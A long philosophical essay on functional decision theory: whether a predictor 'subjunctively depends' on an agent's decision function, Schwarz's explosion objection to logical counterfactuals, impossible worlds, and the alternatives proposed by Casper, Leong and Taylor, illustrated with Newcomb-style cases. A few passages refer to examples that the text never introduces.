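Many philosophers hold that having a mind is a matter of running the right computation. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) by arguing that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. (A finite automaton is a simple abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.)

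He assigned labels to physical states after they had occurred. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four distinct physical states, r1 to r4, because its atoms are never arranged in quite the same way twice. If we define "A" as "r1 or r3" and "B" as "r2 or r4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar claim in the early 1990s when he said that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same structure as the program.

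If every rock were running Fiona's algorithm, she couldn't use FDT to choose. Supposing a different output would mean supposing that every rock is different, and she could no longer work out what her choice would get her.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels cover only what the rock happened to do. An object implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules had it started in a different state or received a different input. The rock doesn't meet this condition. A working calculator that has just added 2 and 2 does, because it would have shown 9 if someone had typed 4 + 5.

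Chalmers added a further condition because an object with a reliable clock and a dial with many settings could still count as implementing any automaton that has no inputs. He required the states of the computation to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. On this account, an object implements some computations and not others, though it may well implement more than one.

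The always-cooperating machine fails Chalmers's test for the same reason as the rock. It gives Fiona's answer in the actual game, but would not in games where she would defect. Chalmers's reply therefore gives FDT a principled reason to consider inputs other than the present one, and it rules out the idea that everything computes everything.

Chalmers's account isn't enough by itself. His condition about parts concerns a system's inner workings, and if we apply it in full, two calculators of different designs may no longer count as computing the same function. FDT would have to apply only the requirement about inputs and outputs, which doesn't settle which inputs to include. The random table also meets that requirement. And the conditionals in Chalmers's account vary the input and hold the function fixed, whereas Fiona keeps her input and supposes a different output, which is much stranger.

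### Matches in unrelated places

MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to turn to the literature on physical computation, but he also objects that, on almost all accounts, very many physical processes run very many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might therefore happen to be isomorphic to Fiona's algorithm. If so, when she supposed that her algorithm returned "both boxes", she would have to suppose a different economy as well as a different prediction. The change in the economy could easily outweigh the million dollars, even though it is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

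Chalmers's account can't rule out MacAskill's case, because the case needs only one accidental match that would still hold under different inputs.

A robust match with a complicated function is very unlikely, however. Suppose that Fiona's function gives a yes or no answer to each of 20 different problems. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, so a process that answered at random would have less than one chance in a million of matching hers, and a real agent's function covers far more than 20 problems. The worry is stronger if we describe her function crudely. All sorts of things might match "Take the larger amount if nobody is watching, and otherwise share" under some relabelling. So how seriously to take the economy depends on how finely we describe Fiona's function, which again no one has specified.

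Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, answered MacAskill in comments beneath *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He agrees that a successful account shouldn't imply that very many processes are running very many algorithms at once, and he calls this problem one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. But he thinks that he has other reasons to need facts about which computations are running, because whether an organism is suffering seems to him to depend on what its brain computes. If there are no such facts, nobody can hold a computational theory of mind. This is a problem only for critics who hold such a theory, since others could accept the conclusion.

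Demski also suggests that dependence might be subjective, as many people think probability is. Two reasonable people can start with different probabilities for rain, and few conclude from this that expected utility theory is meaningless. He concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. The analogy is limited, because people who assign different probabilities to rain still agree on what rain is.

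*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* drops the search for a general definition and gives the agent a procedure:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for processes that are probably isomorphic to your own decision process.
3. For each one, find the output that would be best if the other process followed yours, allowing for the probability that the match isn't real.
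4. If the best of these beats CDT's act, choose it. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

Step 2 relies on ordinary evidence. A near-exact copy or a faithful simulation is an easy case. Two sorting programs that use different methods still produce the same sorted list. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can test it on varied inputs and look for outputs that differ from her own. A match can be partial, so two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a low offer. The economy is excluded because no one has found a match there that an agent could detect and use.

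This is probably how a sensible person would go about it, and it's more definite than anything in the original papers, but the procedure's last step has a flaw. Suppose the predictor is a perfect simulator. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends taking both boxes and values this at $1,000 plus $1,000,000 × p, where p is Fiona's current confidence that box B is full. If she expects to take one box, she should be almost certain that B is full. CDT then values taking both at about $1,001,000, which is more than one-boxing is worth, so she goes back to CDT and takes both. The predictor will have foreseen this and left B empty. To fix this, the procedure needs a rule about what Fiona may believe about the box while she is still deciding.

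### The Scottish and English predictor

Even a perfect account of when two systems compute the same function would not cover predictors who don't compute the agent's function at all. MacAskill's examples include a predictor who fills box B for Scots but not for the English, one who knows how the agent has acted before, and one who has painted the transparent box green because green is the agent's favourite colour and the agent will struggle not to pick up a green box. A predictor who is only somewhat better than chance can still set up a Newcomb problem.

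MacAskill says that on the most natural reading, FDT treats all these predictions as mere statistical correlations, so Fiona should take both boxes. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt the theory.

Demski accepts that FDT two-boxes more often than he would like, but he doubts that this case is an example. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, where the agent's act is good evidence about what is in the box, from functional ones, where the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. The transparent version is functional but not evidential, since the agent can already see the money. There may well be problems that are evidential but not functional, and two-boxing may be correct in those.

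The payoffs support his argument if Fiona knows how the predictor works. If she is Scottish, box B is full, and she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only B. If she is English, box B is empty, and she gets $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking only B. Either way she does better with both boxes, and leaving the $1,000 behind can't make her Scottish. Another commenter observes that even an evidential theorist might agree. An Englishwoman who knows the rule knows that no English person finds the million, so taking only box B would give her no evidence that the million is there.

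MacAskill heard the suggestion from Demski before publishing, and replies that it removes much of the motivation for FDT. He thinks the case for one-boxing never depended on whether the predictor ran a simulation or used some other method. That may be true for people who one-box because one-boxers end up rich, but Yudkowsky and Soares base their case on the difference between a predictor and a lesion. By that distinction, a predictor who looks only at nationality is like the lesion.

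Demski has another reply that doesn't give up on one-boxing. Scots may have a reason for choosing as they do, and Fiona may share it. Suppose she is a Scot inclined to take both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots heard as children. If her reasoning had come out the other way, perhaps theirs would have too. Suppose, for example, that the predictor fills the box for any nationality in which more than half the people take one box. If 45% of Scots already do, another 10% would bring the total to 55%, so Fiona should take one box. If only 30% do, the extra 10% would still leave the box empty, so she should take both.

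This calculation is coherent and shows that a predictor who has never heard of Fiona can still depend on how she reasons. But it takes the 10% as an input. Hearing the same story as a child isn't the same as computing the same function, and Demski offers the figure as an illustration and doesn't claim to know how to measure it.

### From a mere cause to a predictor

MacAskill next objects that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a statistical regularity, so FDT's advice must change abruptly somewhere between them.

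Let S be a physical condition, like the lesion, that tends to make people take one box and also tends to put money in box B. S is then only a common cause, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that someone examines S, sees that it will make Fiona take one box, and fills box B for that reason. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, because an agent is making predictions. But it seems arbitrary for the recommendation to change because the influence of S passes through another agent. That agent might barely understand what she is doing, and FDT would have to switch its recommendation at some precise level of understanding.

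He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more complicated and agent-like until it is a full predictor. At some point in the series, a tiny change in S's physical make-up would change whether Fiona ought to leave the $1,000 behind.

The presumption about the inspector looks mistaken. A commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that FDT recommends one-boxing only if S depends on Fiona's decision, and adding someone to look at S doesn't change what S depends on. If S is a lesion, reading it off a scan is no different from reading someone's nationality off a passport. If S is the detailed wiring of Fiona's brain, it might well carry the output of her function, but it would have done so before anyone looked.

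The series is harder to answer. Demski points out that abrupt changes in advice are common in decision theory. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a slight improvement to the worse act changes which one to choose. If a weighted coin determines which of two causal structures an agent is in, then at some weighting a tiny adjustment will reverse CDT's advice too. The objection would therefore succeed only if the values FDT assigns to acts also changed abruptly.

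We can test that with a simple model. Suppose that the predictor reads a share w of her predictions off Fiona's decision function and gets all of these right. She bases the rest on something unrelated to it, such as a passport, and in those cases box B is full with probability r. Then:

- One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × w + $1,000,000 × r × (1 − w).
- Two-boxing is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × r × (1 − w).

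In the second line the $1,000 is certain, and the million is there only if the prediction didn't come from her function. The difference between the two lines is $1,000,000 × w − $1,000, so Fiona should take one box if w is above 0.001. At w = 0.0005, one-boxing is worse by $500, and at w = 0.002 it is better by $1,000. Close to the threshold the two choices are worth almost the same, so she loses very little if she misjudges which side she is on.

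If Fiona doesn't know the predictor's method, she can treat w as her probability that the prediction came from her function, much like the probability that an unsure agent gives to an arrow in her graph. So low a threshold takes some of the sting out of MacAskill's claim that FDT two-boxes in most realistic cases, at least with these sums. (In general w has to exceed the amount in box A divided by the amount that might be in box B. With only $2,000 at stake in B, she would need w to be above one half.)

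So the form of FDT's advice is fine if w means something. In a mixture it does, because we stipulated that each prediction came either from Fiona's function or from something unrelated. But each case in MacAskill's series is a single process, not a mixture, and each resembles Fiona's reasoning a little more than the one before. When a shrewd person predicts from a good gut sense of who will take one box, does she compute 30% of Fiona's function, compute a different function that agrees with it 30% of the time, or notice something about Fiona's manner that has nothing to do with how Fiona will decide?

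We can't work out w from her success rate. If 90% of Scots take one box and 90% of the English take both, a predictor who goes only by passports is right 90% of the time but has a w of zero. A predictor who runs an exact simulation nine times out of ten, and is wrong the other time, has the same success rate and a w of 0.9. Other proposals measure how closely two facts are related without counting successes. *Operationalizing FDT*, for example, suggests that logical facts depend on each other if their shortest proofs share structure. But nobody has used any of these proposals to calculate w for a shrewd judge of character.

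*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice switches and says it can switch more than once. Fiona takes both boxes against the passport predictor and, usually, against the shrewd human. She takes one box against a full simulator. If she then becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box if she is and both if she isn't. The post explains each switch by whether Fiona can find a match she can use, but it relies on judgement for the shrewd human, the case where w would be most useful.

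It does suggest one promising test, vetting predictors with randomised trials. One could pick people at random, convince them to take one box before the predictor meets them, and count how many predictions change. None would change for the passport predictor, and all would for a perfect simulator. If 30% changed for the shrewd human, that would be a natural estimate of w.

### Casper's definition

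In *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, Stephen Casper (2020) proposed a definition close to this test. A predictor subjunctively depends on an agent, A, to the extent that she relies on "correlations that cannot be confounded by my choice of what source code A runs". Casper thinks that questions in decision theory are about which source code to run, not which choice to make by some unpredictable free will. On this view, FDT uses CDT to choose the source code with which to enter a situation, and he would have preferred to call it "meta-causal".

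Here, confounding a correlation means breaking it. The predictor who looks only at eye colour, for example, expects blue-eyed people to take both boxes. If we program a blue-eyed agent to take only one box, the predictor will get her wrong and the correlation will break, so there is no dependence. If the predictor instead simulates whatever code we install, no choice of code will break the correlation, so there is dependence.

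The definition has three advantages. It doesn't require an account of when two systems compute the same function. It replaces the impossible supposition that a function returned something else with the ordinary supposition that a machine ran different code. It also allows for degrees, as w does.

Casper wanted it mainly for predictors who know an agent only from her behaviour, such as one who infers something about her code from watching her in earlier Newcomb problems. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition left these predictors out. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the agent was computing the same decision function when she made those earlier choices, so the observations depend on that function and the prediction depends on the observations. This seems right, provided that her function hasn't changed since. Casper later conceded that he should have been more careful about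 what the original definition covered.

Other comments question the idea of choosing source code at all. One reader, in a draft summary for a newsletter on AI alignment, liked the definition but noted that FDT should also apply to humans, who don't control their source code. Casper answered that people can acquire new habits and ways of thinking. Another reader saw a regress, because whatever chooses the code must also run on code, which something else must have chosen.

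The most important objection for FDT is that Casper has changed the question. One commenter on the wider family of theories that includes FDT says that such a theory chooses the output of a fixed algorithm and "does not in the moment choose which algorithm to have". Yudkowsky and Soares also say explicitly that Fiona asks what would happen if her decision process reached a different conclusion, not what would happen if she used a different process.

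In the commenter's example, the two questions have different answers. A being called Alpha inspects people's source code. She rewards those whose code chooses whichever option comes first alphabetically and punishes everyone else, even those who make the same choice for other reasons. If Fiona could choose her code, she should choose the alphabetical kind. But no output of her present algorithm would earn her the reward, and the commenter thinks alphabetical code would be useful to have but not rational.

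The definition also depends on when the code is chosen. Suppose a predictor copied Fiona's code yesterday and ran it overnight. If we had reprogrammed Fiona before that, the copy would have changed with her and the prediction would have stayed accurate, but if we reprogram her this morning, the copy stays the same and the correlation breaks. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona chooses after the predictor has left, so to count the predictor as dependent, she has to imagine picking her code at some earlier time. A causal theorist would also tell her to pick one-boxing code at that time, if she had the chance.

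Yudkowsky and Soares want their definition to cover two species that independently develop the same way of making decisions, as with the alien calculator. But changing Fiona's code, at any time, would not change the code of an alien who has never had contact with her. If we extend Casper's test from predictions to a twin's choices, the alien's choice does not depend on Fiona's, so by that test she should defect against an alien who reasons exactly as she does.

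## Supposing that a function returned a different output

Casper's test changes Fiona's code, which avoids impossible suppositions but fails to cover the alien twin. FDT as published leaves her code alone and changes what it returns. This covers the alien twin, but it requires Fiona to suppose something that could not have been true.

If something took the same input and returned a different output, it would be a different function. So to compare her options, Fiona needs a logical counterfactual for each option except the one she ends up choosing.

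### The argument from explosion

Schwarz's main objection to these suppositions, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, starts from proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together and adds 1. No prime on her list divides the result, so the list must have left one out, which contradicts the supposition. Schwarz observes that mathematicians accept each line of such a proof as something that would be so if there were a largest prime, including the contradiction at the end. His argument then goes like this:

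1. If one statement follows mathematically from another, it would be true if the other were true.
2. FDT returns "only B" in Newcomb's problem, so "FDT returns 'both'" is a mathematical falsehood.
3. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood.
4. So if FDT returned "both", everything would be true. Box B would be empty, it would contain a million dollars, and it would contain a round square.
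5. The same goes for every option that FDT rejects, so Fiona has no way of ranking her options.

A short derivation shows why logicians accept the third premise, strange as it sounds. If 6288 + 1048 were 7000, then 7336 would equal 7000, because the sum is also 7336. Subtracting 7000 from both sides gives 336 = 0, dividing by 336 gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives 1,000,000 = 0. A full box would then hold the same amount as an empty one.

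A similar trick works for statements that aren't about numbers. Suppose FDT returns "both". Then "FDT returns 'both' or box B is full" is true, because its first half is. But FDT doesn't return "both", so the second half must be true, and box B is full. We can prove in the same way that the box is empty.

Putting this into the formula for expected utility gives silly results. Every outcome has probability 1 under the impossible supposition, so adding up the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem makes two-boxing worth $2,002,000, against $990,000 for one-boxing. If FDT therefore returned "both", one-boxing would become the impossible option, and it would be worth $2,002,000 instead. (Probabilities that add up to 4 aren't really probabilities, which is a further problem.)

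*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay about this objection, tries to use the explosion to FDT's advantage. Supposing that FDT returns the output it actually returns doesn't lead to a contradiction, because the supposition is true. If we could rule out every option whose supposition lets us prove that 0 = 1, we would be left with FDT's recommendation. The essay concludes that this probably won't work, since nobody has an axiomatic system for FDT and failing to find a proof of consistency doesn't show that a supposition is inconsistent. A simpler difficulty is that an agent whose function returned "both" would find that "both" passed the test and "only B" failed it. So Fiona could use the test to learn what her function returns, but she wants to know what it should return.

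Schwarz says only that FDT is doomed if supposition works as it seems to in these proofs. The best reply is probably to deny the first premise.

### Trivial truths and impossible worlds

Philosophers were arguing about counterpossibles long before FDT. On David Lewis's account in *Counterfactuals* (1973), "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the conditional is true whatever C is. Timothy Williamson has defended this view at length. He grants that many of these conditionals sound false, but he thinks this is because we rely on a rule of thumb that treats "if A, then C" and "if A, then not C" as incompatible. The rule works well when A is possible but fails when it isn't.

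If Lewis and Williamson are right, it is true that box B would be empty if FDT returned "both", and also true that it would be full in that case, so Fiona learns nothing useful from either claim.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and deny that it matters. They describe the scenarios Fiona imagines as tools for evaluating acts, like notes on scratch paper, which needn't be beliefs or correspond to possible worlds. So perhaps she doesn't need any English counterfactual to be true. But Yudkowsky and Soares also complain that CDT's scenarios are malformed, and for that they need a standard for a good scenario. Their standard is that Fiona should change all and only the things that subjunctively depend on her function's output, and they explain subjunctive dependence by what *would* differ if the output did.

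The other option is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. Daniel Nolan defended this in a 1997 paper, and Francesco Berto and Mark Jago develop it in *Impossible Worlds* (2019). An impossible world needn't include everything that follows from what holds in it, so 6288 + 1048 can be 7000 there without 1 being 0. That blocks Schwarz's first premise. Nolan's best-known example is about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. If Hobbes had secretly managed it, sick children in the mountains of South America wouldn't have cared. This seems true, and not merely because squaring the circle is impossible, since it seems false that they would have cared a great deal.

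FDT needs this sort of theory, but it isn't enough by itself. FDT returns "both" in one impossible world where box B is empty and in another where it is full. To get an answer, we have to specify which of these worlds is closer to ours. Nolan suggests that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. That is plausible, but it doesn't help Fiona, because her function returns "both" only in impossible worlds.

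### The nearest world where the sum is different

In Yudkowsky and Soares's own example, this means asking which of the worlds where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336 is most like ours.

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that we wouldn't recognise a world in which a function returned a different output. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so if one mathematical truth fails, then either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true. In either case, he imagines a world without atoms or electrons, and so without anything of value. If the same is true of FDT's outputs, every option that Fiona rejects leads to a worthless world. Whatever she chooses then looks best by comparison.

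MacAskill assumes that a change to one sum spreads through the rest of mathematics, but in an impossible world it needn't. There could be a world in which this one sum comes to 7000 and everything else is the same, including electrons. But "everything else" seems to include what calculators show, and a world in which they still show 7336 is more like ours than one in which they all show 7000. So the nearest world is arguably one in which the sum is different but the difference has no visible effect. In Newcomb's problem, Fiona's function would return "both" while she still took one box and the predictor still expected her to. She would get the same money whatever the function returned, so FDT would give her no reason to prefer one output to another.

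To get the answers FDT is meant to give, we have to keep the links between a function and whatever computes it, and cut the links between that function and the rest of mathematics. We could build this into the similarity ordering by counting a world where a calculator gets a sum wrong as less like ours than a world where the sum itself is different. But then we'd need to know what computes what before we could order the worlds. We can also analyse counterfactuals with causal models, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers and that Pearl's do operator belongs to. The do operator keeps and cuts the right links in a dependence graph, provided someone has already drawn the graph correctly.

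*Contaminated Worlds Theory* goes through five things that "6288 + 1048 isn't 7336" could mean, and then raises similar questions about FDT:

| How the sum could be false | What else changes | What the same reading would mean for FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Literally, with no change to anyone's conventions | Subtracting from both sides, 0 isn't equal to 0, and no number equals itself | The laws of logic are different |
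| Addition has an exception for this one pair of numbers | The order in which one groups the numbers in a sum can now matter | FDT has an exception for this one input |
| "+" stands for a different operation, such as subtraction | Most other sums change too | FDT uses a different procedure |
| "1048" names a different number | Only the notation | "FDT" names something else |
| The right side of the equation is in base 16 | Only the notation (7336 would be written 1CA8) | As above |

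Changes of notation are irrelevant, since nobody thinks FDT would give different advice if we used its name for something else. The literal reading leads back to explosion. The remaining options are a single exception or a different procedure. It matters which of these Fiona supposes, because an exception leaves FDT's other outputs unchanged, while a new procedure could change any of them.

Even a single exception has further consequences. To add 6288 and 1048 by columns, you first add 8 + 8 to get 16, write 6 and carry 1. For the answer to end in 0, either 8 + 8 has to come out differently, which would change many other sums, or the steps all stay the same and column addition no longer gives the right answer. Fiona's function also works in steps. It calculates that one option is worth $990,000 and the other $11,000, then returns the option with the larger number. When she supposes that it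 returned "both", she could be supposing that it got different numbers, that 11,000 is larger than 990,000, or that everything went as usual until the last line.

The do operator takes the last of these options, since it sets the output and cuts it off from whatever produced it. That is probably the best choice. Lewis handled ordinary acts in a similar way, by supposing a small miracle shortly before the agent acts. But his miracles happen at a particular time and place, and a function's output has neither. Schwarz similarly thinks we understand fairly well how to suppose that a specific event went differently at a specific time, but have no good models for supposing that a rule gave a different answer always and everywhere, even when this is possible.

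### What stays the same

Schwarz then asks about FDT's other outputs. If FDT actually returns B in one problem and B′ in another, and we suppose that it returned A in the first instead, can we assume that it would still have returned B′ in the second? If not, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

The published formula settles this in a sense, because it gives each input its own node. Supposing a different output for one input leaves FDT's outputs for other inputs unchanged unless someone has drawn a connection between the nodes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, the probability that Fiona takes both boxes when she sees an empty box is the same whichever output she supposes for seeing a full one.

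However, Yudkowsky and Soares let other outputs vary in one of their own examples. Fiona values getting fit at $1,000,000 and skipping a gym session at $1,000, and getting fit will take a few dozen sessions. They say that if today's decision doesn't differ in any relevant way from later ones, she should assume that she'll keep going if she goes today and keep skipping if she skips, so she goes.

Suppose Fiona needs 36 trips to get fit. If all 36 decisions change together, going is worth $1,000,000 and skipping is worth $36,000. If the other 35 stay fixed at "skip", going today costs her $1,000 and doesn't make her fit. But by next week Fiona will have another week of memories, so strictly speaking her input will be different, and so will her node. To treat the decisions as one node, somebody has to decide that those memories aren't relevant.

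Once one output can change another, it's hard to say which other outputs should change too. Suppose that next week's appointment is with the dentist. A function that returned "skip" for the gym might give too much weight to comfort, and such a function would return "skip" for the dentist too. Fiona's dental health would then give her a reason to go to the gym.

The problem also arises between people. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, he is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A commenter objected in 2022 that the father's problem can't have been the same, because the father's existence didn't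 depend on the choice in the way the son's does. Schwarz replied that he had only claimed *reason to believe* it was the same, and that he'd like to see someone apply FDT to the case properly.

The commenter has a point, since the father had different beliefs and therefore a different node. But if that separates father and son, it also separates Fiona from her future self at the gym and from any twin whose memories differ slightly from hers. FDT needs a rule for linking some different inputs and not others, and the formula doesn't provide one.

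Another commenter on Schwarz's post worried about what happens to facts the agent can plainly see. In Schwarz's tidied-up version of the case, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have given him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. Fred supposes that FDT returns "give it back", which leaves him with $11, and then that it returns "keep it", which leaves him with $10. So he hands over the $9, even though he has all $20 in his wallet. The commenter wonders whether Fred is supposed to hallucinate a smaller sum in his wallet while he considers keeping the money.

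FDT gives definite, though not necessarily good, advice here because we know how Alice decided what to pay. Its advice was less definite in the gym case because nobody had specified which of Fiona's decisions are linked.

### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical for several reasons. One is their comparison with mathematicians who reason about unproved conjectures, such as the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

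A mathematician who doesn't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true can still work out what follows if it is false, such as that there is a largest pair of twin primes. A comment beneath *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a post by Jessica Taylor, uses a standard pair of sentences to illustrate how this differs from the reasoning in FDT. Anyone who knows Kennedy was murdered should accept the sentence "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did." "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" is a much stranger claim. The mathematician's reasoning is like the first sentence, while FDT's is about what *would* have happened.

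Fiona is a bit like the mathematician while she's still deciding, since she doesn't yet know what her function returns. But her calculation in Newcomb's problem takes only two lines. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should be almost certain she'll take one box, and that this doesn't stop her from considering what would happen if she took both. Once she is almost certain, supposing that she takes both is more like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 7000.

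Fiona and a mathematician also use the consequences of a supposition differently. A mathematician who derives a contradiction from the falsity of the twin prime conjecture has proved the conjecture, so she stops supposing that it's false. If Fiona derives a contradiction from "my function returns 'both'", she still has to work out how much money that option would have got her. Mathematical practice is therefore good evidence that people can reason about a supposition that may turn out to be impossible, but not much evidence that they can reason about one they know to be impossible.

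Yudkowsky and Soares also say that FDT agents don't need to evaluate impossible suppositions in general. They only need to work out things like how a particular predictor's prediction would change if FDT had a different output. This may well be easier than saying whether the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. If the predictor runs a copy of Fiona's code, hardly anyone would disagree about the answer.

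This doesn't answer Schwarz, because a single false supposition is enough for an explosion. The class of questions is also wider than it first appears. Besides the gym, Yudkowsky and Soares want FDT to cover a case in which ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to get to a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Neither case involves a predictor, and the voters needn't be copies of one another.

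Their last reason is that people already handle these questions fairly well, so reasonable methods must exist even if nobody has written them down. Schwarz himself gives some support for this in an exchange about a plane with three identical autopilots. The plane follows the majority, so a cosmic ray that scrambles one autopilot does no harm. A commenter argued that an FDT autopilot would crash, because to suppose that it issued a different command now, it would have to suppose that all three had issued that command at every similar moment in the past, which contradicts the instruments.

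Schwarz disagreed. In his version, three pilots vote on whether to continue or divert, and have voted to continue in the last few rounds. If FDT advised diverting, he said, then presumably they would all have voted to divert in the past. He thinks it's crazy to base a decision on that, but he had no trouble saying how they would have voted. This is compatible with his view, in an earlier comment, that FDT is "still only a sketch", because people can get easy cases right without a general theory. But when he imagines the pilots voting differently, he may just be imagining pilots who follow some other rule, which isn't impossible.

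Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, argue that its rivals have the same problem. They point out that if the world is deterministic, a causal theorist can really perform only one act, yet she imagines performing others. This is true, but a different act would conflict only with the past or with the laws of nature, and both could have been different. They also say that causal theorists imagine the act changing while the agent's decision function stays the same. Schwarz doesn't recognise this as CDT, because when he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function returned "one box".

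Abram Demski made a bolder argument in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He called specifying logical counterfactuals "a grave difficulty" and said it would seem damning to him if any other approach could avoid it. He thought none could, because "physics is math", so even causal counterfactuals must ultimately be mathematical. Another commenter replied that we can describe a physical system by mathematical rules and ask what those rules would lead to if the system were in a different state, without changing the mathematics. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

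He had also said that EDT has trouble when an agent can prove what she is going to do, and this part of his argument still holds. She gives every other act a probability of zero, so she can't condition on those acts. EDT therefore has a version of the problem for such agents, but it's much less clear that CDT does.

### Supposing something possible instead

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a way to avoid impossible suppositions. In a variant they call FDT′, the agent works out how well she would do if she used each of a list of other functions in place of her own, then acts as the best one would. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted *her own* function. For the prediction to match her act, she would have to imagine that everyone who predicts her function predicts it as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

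The idea of supposing that Fiona used a different function seems to have been given up too quickly. If the predictor studied Fiona, we can suppose that she had been using the other function all along and that the predictor studied that one. Nothing about this is impossible. The objection is stronger for twins, because if Fiona imagines using a different function, her twin in the next room is still using the old one, and so is the alien.

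Schwarz suggests a different replacement in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is an ordinary supposition, since there are possible agents who choose A. They might not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares treat the agent as certain that she follows FDT and hold this fixed in everything she imagines, and he assumes they have a reason they don't give.

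Putting Fiona's disposition into an ordinary causal graph and applying the do operator to it works surprisingly well. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is downstream of her disposition, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem the lesion is upstream, so she smokes. She also refuses to pay blackmailers who are good enough at predicting her. In Procreation, Schwarz's disposition has no effect on what his father did, so he can stay childless and still exist.

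The hard case is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Neither twin's disposition causes the other's, so on the causal graph, changing Fiona's doesn't change her twin's, and she defects. She could instead hold fixed that they are twins. Then her twin's disposition changes with hers, and she cooperates. Both worlds are possible, but Schwarz's supposition doesn't determine which one she should use. Yudkowsky and Soares may hold fixed that she follows FDT because this keeps the twins' choices matched.

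Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes changing the function everywhere at once. If Fiona's function f returns "only B", we find another function f′ that returns "both" on the same input and otherwise resembles f. We then replace f with f′ in every process that subjunctively depends on f, including the twin, the predictor and the alien. Even with the alien included, this supposes nothing impossible, because there is a possible world in which two species both adopted f′. But Leong leaves open in what respects f′ has to resemble f, which is Schwarz's question about the other outputs. We also need to know which processes to change.

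Part of Leong's answer is that the links depend on what the agent knows. He imagines two people who must each choose A or B. A predictor knows that each will choose A if she hears that the other will choose A, and also if she hears that the other will choose the same as her. Someone who hears the first should treat the other's choice as fixed, while someone who hears the second should treat the two choices as linked. If they hear different things, one is right to see a link and the other is right not to.

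Sometimes only one choice is consistent with what an agent knows. If a perfect predictor puts $1 million in a transparent box only for people who will leave behind the $1,000 in another box, then anyone who sees the million must be about to leave the $1,000. Leong's solution is to erase some of what the agent knows. If we delete the fact that the box is full, two consistent possibilities remain. In one, she sees a full box and takes only that box. In the other, she sees an empty box and takes both. She does better in the first, so he recommends one-boxing.

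Erasing a single fact isn't always enough. Leong adds a second stage to the problem, where people who took one box choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and people who took both choose between nothing and $10 million. If we erase everything about how the agent decides, taking one box no longer has a definite value, because some one-boxers will pick the $1,000. Leong therefore compares plans that cover both stages. The best plan that starts with one box gets the agent $1,002,000 and the best that starts with both gets $10,001,000, so the agent should take both.

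He concludes that logical counterfactuals are a matter of knowing which information to erase. But we could instead erase the fact that the predictor is perfect and keep the fact that the box is full. Then there are again two consistent stories, in which she takes one box and gets $1,000,000 or takes both and gets $1,001,000, so she should take both. We can therefore get either FDT's answer or CDT's, depending on which fact we erase, and consistency doesn't favour either.

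Jessica Taylor rejects logical counterfactuals altogether. In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, she says that nobody has given a good account of them, and that in a sense nobody could, because one can only reason about an incoherent world for so long before reaching a contradiction. She calls her first alternative counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there are no facts about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. There is only her uncertainty about what she will do, together with her belief that it's up to her. This takes the comparison with open conjectures at face value, and it has the same weakness, since an agent who can work out her own choice in advance has no uncertainty left to use. (A program that reasons in this way can also prove misleading conditionals about the options it won't take.)

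Taylor's second alternative is policy-dependent source code. If Fiona considers taking both boxes, she supposes that she is running a program that takes both boxes. The predictor read that program and left box B empty, and the whole story is consistent. In the comments on *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, a reader asks why this is better than keeping the program fixed and imagining that it ran differently. The reply is that it doesn't lead to logical incoherence.

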